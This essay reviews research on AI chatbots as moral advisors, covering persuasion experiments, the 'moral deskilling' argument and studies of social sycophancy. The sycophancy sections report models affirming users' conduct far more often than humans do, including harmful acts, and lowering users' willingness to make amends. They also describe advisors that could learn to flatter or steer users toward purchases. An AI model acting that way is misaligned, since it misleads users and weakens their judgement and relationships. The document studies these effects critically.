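The first petition experiment also tested effort by letting people click up to 100 times to raise 3p per click for the organisation. A persuasive conversation led to only 2.3 more clicks on average, worth about 7p, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when the child poverty petition was excluded. Getting people to do something tedious for a cause seems harder than getting them to sign a petition.

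The other choices were also cheap. The canvassers and Claude were competing for a £1 bonus that participants had only just received. Even the £97 was a prize that people would probably never win, so promising half of it to charity cost them much less than writing a cheque. People who make such promises may be less willing to give up a weekend for a sick neighbour, or to admit a mistake that could get them fired. Advice might also matter more in those cases, because people think harder about them, but these experiments can't show whether it does.

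The researchers also did not test whether people extended their concern to similar cases. If a chatbot had made Tom care more about farm animals, he should also be more willing to help hens. The closest evidence, from the first petition experiment, is discouraging. People could redirect the money they had raised to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator, and the persuasive chatbots made them 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it with the organisation behind their petition. Some may have had good reasons, since GiveWell would not necessarily help pigs or reform elections. But we would also expect this result if the chatbots had promoted loyalty to a particular organisation more than a general concern to do good.

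The long follow-up is valuable because few experiments on behavior have one, but it came after a single conversation of about ten minutes. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice every week for a year might develop a habit of thinking about other people or a habit of asking the chatbot what to do.

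## What does regular use do to a person's own moral ability?

Someone could consult a chatbot about every hard decision for ten years, get good advice each time, and still end up worse at making such decisions on their own. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls this loss of ability through lack of practice "moral deskilling". She made the argument in 2015 and later co-wrote a paper with Liu and others that applies it to artificial moral advisors.

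### Skill, practice and advice

Landes and colleagues adopt Vallor's argument, which has roughly five steps:

1. Acting morally takes skill, because no formula covers every situation. A person has to notice what matters in each one and work out what it calls for.
2. People gain and keep this skill through repeated practice in suitable conditions.
3. An advisor that settles moral problems for people gives them less practice.
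4. People who rely on such an advisor therefore become less skilled.
5. Moral skill is valuable in itself, so good advice does not make up for losing it.

The first step doesn't depend on virtue ethics. Landes and colleagues point out that applying a utilitarian rule also takes attention and interpretation, since a utilitarian has to recognise who a decision will affect before adding up the effects.

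The third step is truer of some advice than of other advice. Before Nadia could ask whether to tell her father that her dead mother was out shopping, she had to notice that there was a moral question. After the chatbot answered, she still had to say the words kindly while he watched her face. The advice replaced only her weighing of whether to tell him. She also makes dozens of decisions a day that she has no time to ask about, such as whether to correct him when he calls her by her mother's name. She would lose more practice if she let the chatbot write her messages to the family, because finding the words for an apology is part of moral skill.

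How much practice she loses also depends on what she would have done otherwise. If she would have thought the problem through herself, the chatbot has replaced her own deliberation. If she would have asked her aunt, it has replaced another advisor, and few people worry that asking relatives for advice causes deskilling.

But an aunt gets tired of being asked, and sooner or later tells Nadia, "You already know the answer." Liu and colleagues say that a good human mentor eventually withdraws, whereas an artificial advisor is always available and would be unable to determine when to withdraw. They add that people may come to think it wrong to decide without it. This seems most likely among conscientious people. If the advisor's judgement is slightly better than Nadia's, she has a reason to consult it every time, and no single consultation does her noticeable harm.

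Landes and colleagues defend the fifth step by contrasting moral skill with map reading, which is useful only for getting somewhere. They argue that moral skill contributes to a virtuous character and, even when it doesn't, is an integral part of being human. In their view, becoming a better cook or driver could not compensate for losing it.

The appeal to being human is not very persuasive by itself, since humans have also always found their way without machines. A more practical reason to keep moral skill is that people need it to use moral advice well. Nadia needs it to realise that the chatbot has heard only her side of a quarrel, or that its advice about her mother doesn't apply to the sale of her father's house. So even a consequentialist who sees no value in the skill itself has a reason to worry about people losing it.

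### The comparison with satellite navigation

Landes and colleagues compare moral deskilling to the effect of constantly using satellite navigation. Citing research by Dahmani and Bohbot, they say such use leads people to lose their sense of orientation. The comparison is apt in one way, because a driver can follow spoken directions without paying attention to the route, and a chatbot user can do the right thing without thinking about why it is right.

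A driver, however, can switch the device on for every journey, whereas most moral decisions come up too quickly for anyone to consult a chatbot. Even heavy users therefore keep practising, which is a reason to expect less deskilling among them than among drivers.

On the other hand, moral deskilling would be harder to notice. A driver whose navigation device fails soon finds out that she is lost. If Nadia becomes less fair to her brother, he may stop phoning, and she can blame that on his selfishness.

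Poor feedback also makes unaided practice less valuable than the deskilling argument assumes. A man may apologise for thirty years in a way that always blames the other person. He would probably learn more from one honest comment than from another ten years of apologising, and a chatbot could make that comment.

### When advice trains people

In reply to the deskilling argument, Landes and colleagues argue that the danger comes from advisors that give recommendations without explaining them, and that a Socratic advisor could avoid it. They also cite research by Shin and others, who found that professional Go players improved after watching how AI plays.

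The Go players had advantages that most people who ask for moral advice lack. They were already experts, they could see who had won, and they had to play their matches without the machine. Someone who wanted to train her moral judgement could partly recreate these conditions by writing down her own answer before asking the chatbot and then looking for considerations she had missed, but few people will do this when they are upset and want an answer.

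Evidence on productivity is less encouraging. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) cites research by Chen and others in which AI raised people's productivity in the short run but reduced their longer-run gains. This is a warning for anyone measuring the effects of moral advice, because how well people do with help is a poor guide to how well they would do without it. But the size of the loss in productivity gains can't be used to estimate any loss in moral ability, which includes noticing other people's needs and caring about them. Someone who gets worse at a technique at work needn't care any less about the result.

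No published study seems to have measured people's moral ability before and after months of using an advisor. *Tailored to you* (2026), a longer-term study, comes closer in method, but it examines how personalising a model affects people's interactions with it rather than their moral skill.

A suitable study would randomly assign people to use an advisor or not for perhaps a year, then give everyone new problems to handle alone. This would apply the removal test to a general ability instead of a single decision. Some of the problems should not look like moral problems, such as an email in which a manager quietly shifts the blame for a mistake onto a junior colleague. If the researchers told people that each case was a moral problem, they couldn't tell whether people had become worse at noticing such problems.

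The effect may also depend on age. Stanford University (2026) reports that almost a third of American teenagers use AI for "serious conversations" instead of turning to other people. Adults who have made up after many quarrels may lose a little of their skill at reconciling, but a fifteen-year-old may never develop that skill.

### Advisors that take the user's side

An advisor can train people only if it sometimes tells them they are wrong. Suppose Nadia's brother phones to say he can't visit this month either, and she tells him he'll turn up soon enough when there is money to inherit. She asks a chatbot whether she went too far. It replies that anyone under that much strain would have snapped and that she deserves more support. Both statements may be true, but they don't answer her question.

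*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this social sycophancy, which means affirming the user's actions, outlook or self-image. A model can do this even while contradicting the user. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", it rejects what they said but tells them what they probably hoped to hear.

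Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, on three sets of cases. The first had 3,027 general requests for advice. The second had 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In every case, other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The third had 6,560 statements describing harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

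The headline result, that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, is easy to misread. On the general requests, humans endorsed the person's conduct in 39% of cases. The Decoder interprets the chart as showing that the models scored 38 to 55 percentage points higher, with an average difference of 48 points. That would put the average model at about 87%.

The models also sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit conflicts, which the researchers had selected so that the human figure was zero. In one, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply said visitors should take their rubbish home when there are no bins, but GPT-4o said the person was not at fault. The models endorsed the act in 47% of the harmful statements.

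These rates leave out replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly criticised the conduct, so they overstate how often a user will hear outright approval. For a typical model, they cover only about 885 of the 3,027 general requests.

### One conversation about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined themselves as the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in one of four conflicts, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what that person had done. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns talking with a model about a conflict from their own lives, and the model either took their side or did not. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were with the sycophantic AI, on scales from 1 to 7.

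| Rating | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the advisor's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

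For the real conflicts, people who had talked to the sycophantic model were about 25% more convinced they were right and about 10% less willing to apologise, take the initiative or change their behaviour. They were also about 13% more likely to say they would use the model again. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of people who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

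A warm, human tone made no difference to how convinced people were or how willing they were to make amends. Telling people whether a human or an AI had written the reply made no difference to these either, though they trusted the writer more when told it was human. Sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who considered the advisor objective, and participants often described the sycophantic models as "fair" or "honest".

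The experiments compared an AI that endorses with one that disapproves. They had no neutral condition, because people tended to take neutral replies as approval. The difference could therefore come mainly from criticism making people humbler. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise note that this comparison doesn't show how people would have felt without consulting AI.

It is also unclear whether less conviction was always an improvement. There was a consensus that the person in the imagined conflicts had behaved badly, but some participants in the real ones were presumably in the right, and criticism from a model may have led them to apologise when they had done nothing wrong.

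The evidence about moral ability is indirect. A single conversation changed how people saw one conflict, and people only said they would return to the advisor, which is much weaker than depending on it. But the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. If Nadia discusses every quarrel with an advisor that never brings up her brother's side, she regularly practises leaving him out. Her moral ability would then get worse, even with the frequent practice called for in the deskilling argument.

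### Was Reddit too harsh a standard?

The human answers to the general requests came from popular Reddit replies and professional advice columnists, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Maier and colleagues object that these data came overwhelmingly from Reddit, where people are expected to be argumentative. Shaoshuai Meng similarly doubts that highly rated online comments capture real social interaction, in which people also flatter one another (letter to *Science*, quoted in Simanaitis Says' *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, 2026).

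Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* that no single human standard is right, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant. They chose judges with no stake in the conflict because many users expect an AI to be neutral. Their results also held when the judges were paid online workers instead of Reddit users. They left open whether close friends would be more or less critical than strangers.

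AI advisors were also more affirming than human advisors outside Reddit, in Maier and colleagues' donation experiment. This comparison was better matched, because both groups discussed the same decision with similar instructions. Using prompts from Cheng and colleagues' work, Maier and colleagues found that 87% of the AI advisors explicitly or implicitly affirmed what the person was doing, compared with 47% of the human advisors. Outright challenges were rare, coming from 0% of the AI advisors and 3% of the human advisors.

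But choosing how much of a prize to give away is hardly misconduct, so most of that approval may have been deserved. The AI advisors also wrote about eight times as many words per conversation, which gave them many more chances to say something affirming. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) reports that rewording human replies to sound more open to the other person's view, without changing their conclusions, raised their scores on common measures of social sycophancy. If an advisor gently told Nadia that her remark was cruel, a crude measure might count the gentleness as sycophancy.

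### An advisor that learns what its user likes

Liu and colleagues describe how an advisor that learns from its user might become more sycophantic with use. Suppose Nadia's chatbot at first gives her both sympathy and criticism. She follows the sympathetic suggestions and ignores the rest, so the system learns to offer more sympathy. Her view of her brother hardens, which makes her even less willing to accept criticism, and the system adapts to that too. Eventually it repeats her own opinions back to her, including her biases. Liu and colleagues fear that this could cause moral degradation in individual users and, at worst, increase polarisation between them.

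Cheng and colleagues found that people rate flattering answers more highly. Training a model on such ratings could therefore make it more flattering to millions of users at once, including those who have never rated an answer.

Commercial competition could strengthen both processes. If people return to models that give them approval, a company that makes its model more critical risks losing customers. Liu and colleagues compare this to social media companies, which use algorithms to compete for attention. They worry especially about users who are already deskilled, because a manufacturer could direct these users' moral decisions with little resistance. Erler and Müller mention the cruder possibility that a company programs an advisor to steer users towards choices that benefit the company or its business partners. For example, the advisor might tend to recommend buying something to users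 who feel guilty about how they have treated their family.

Customer satisfaction is a poor check on these effects, because people can follow advice and be happy with it without benefiting. In a trial with a representative British sample of 2,302 people, described in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), some participants discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Of these, 75% later reported following its advice. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* says the researchers asked them two weeks after the conversation, and that 60% reported following the advice even for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations. But the advice brought no lasting gain in well-being compared with casual conversation.

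Well-being is not a measure of morality, since someone who takes good advice and confesses to an affair may be miserable two weeks later. But the trial shows how readily people act on a chatbot's advice about their own lives, or at least say they have.

### Evidence against the loop

Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether sycophantic advice pushes people further in the direction they already favour. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, including investments, forecasts and several moral choices, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then either talked to an AI for about three minutes or went straight to the decision.

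The AI was sycophantic, being 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Yet users who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected the two sides to move apart. Users probably moved closer because even a biased advisor mentions some facts and objections they hadn't considered, and because people who are used to flattery discount it.

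The participants' choices could have moved closer together without anyone judging better, for example if people inclined to be generous gave less and people inclined to be selfish gave more. The decisions were also new to the participants, so they had no past behaviour to defend. Nadia has already said something cruel, so she has more reason to hold on to an excuse.

The results on commercial incentives are more reassuring. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the AI even more sycophantic, people found it less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less keen to use it again. There was also no trend towards more sycophancy over time among 102 other models from 17 companies that were given the same opening messages. These results are compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding that people prefer approval to disapproval, since people may like some flattery but dislike too much of it. In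 that case, competition would keep models moderately flattering rather than make them more and more so. That would still be a problem if people like more flattery than is good for them.

Some people may even prefer an advisor that disagrees with them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas. One was whether to go to a close friend Maya's birthday party or stay at home to prepare a presentation. Three AI advisors replied to each dilemma. For someone who valued kindness above achievement, the replies were as follows:

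| Advisor's recommendation | Its reason | How often people chose such an advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | Caring for Maya includes not overextending yourself | 40% |
| Go to the party | Being there shows Maya that you care | 31% |
| Go to the party | Turning up strengthens your reputation | 29% |

People most often said they would consult the advisor that reasoned from their own values but recommended the opposite course of action. This counts against the idea that users want only agreement, and suggests that Nadia might accept criticism that started from her love for her family.

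The preference was modest, however. Two of the three advisors recommended the option that fitted the person's values, and together they received 60% of the choices. The preference also disappeared when people picked an advisor for new tasks without seeing its recommendations. Park and colleagues used the questionnaire to infer what people would decide instead of asking them, so some participants may have wanted to stay at home all along.

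That last possibility makes the result harder to interpret. Participants tended to rate concern for others above personal success, and their preference for the dissenting advisor seemed stronger in dilemmas where the two conflicted. In those dilemmas, the advisor usually gave a caring reason for the more self-interested choice. Some people may have valued seeing another side of the question. Others may have liked being given an unselfish reason to do what suited them, such as skipping the party for Maya's sake.
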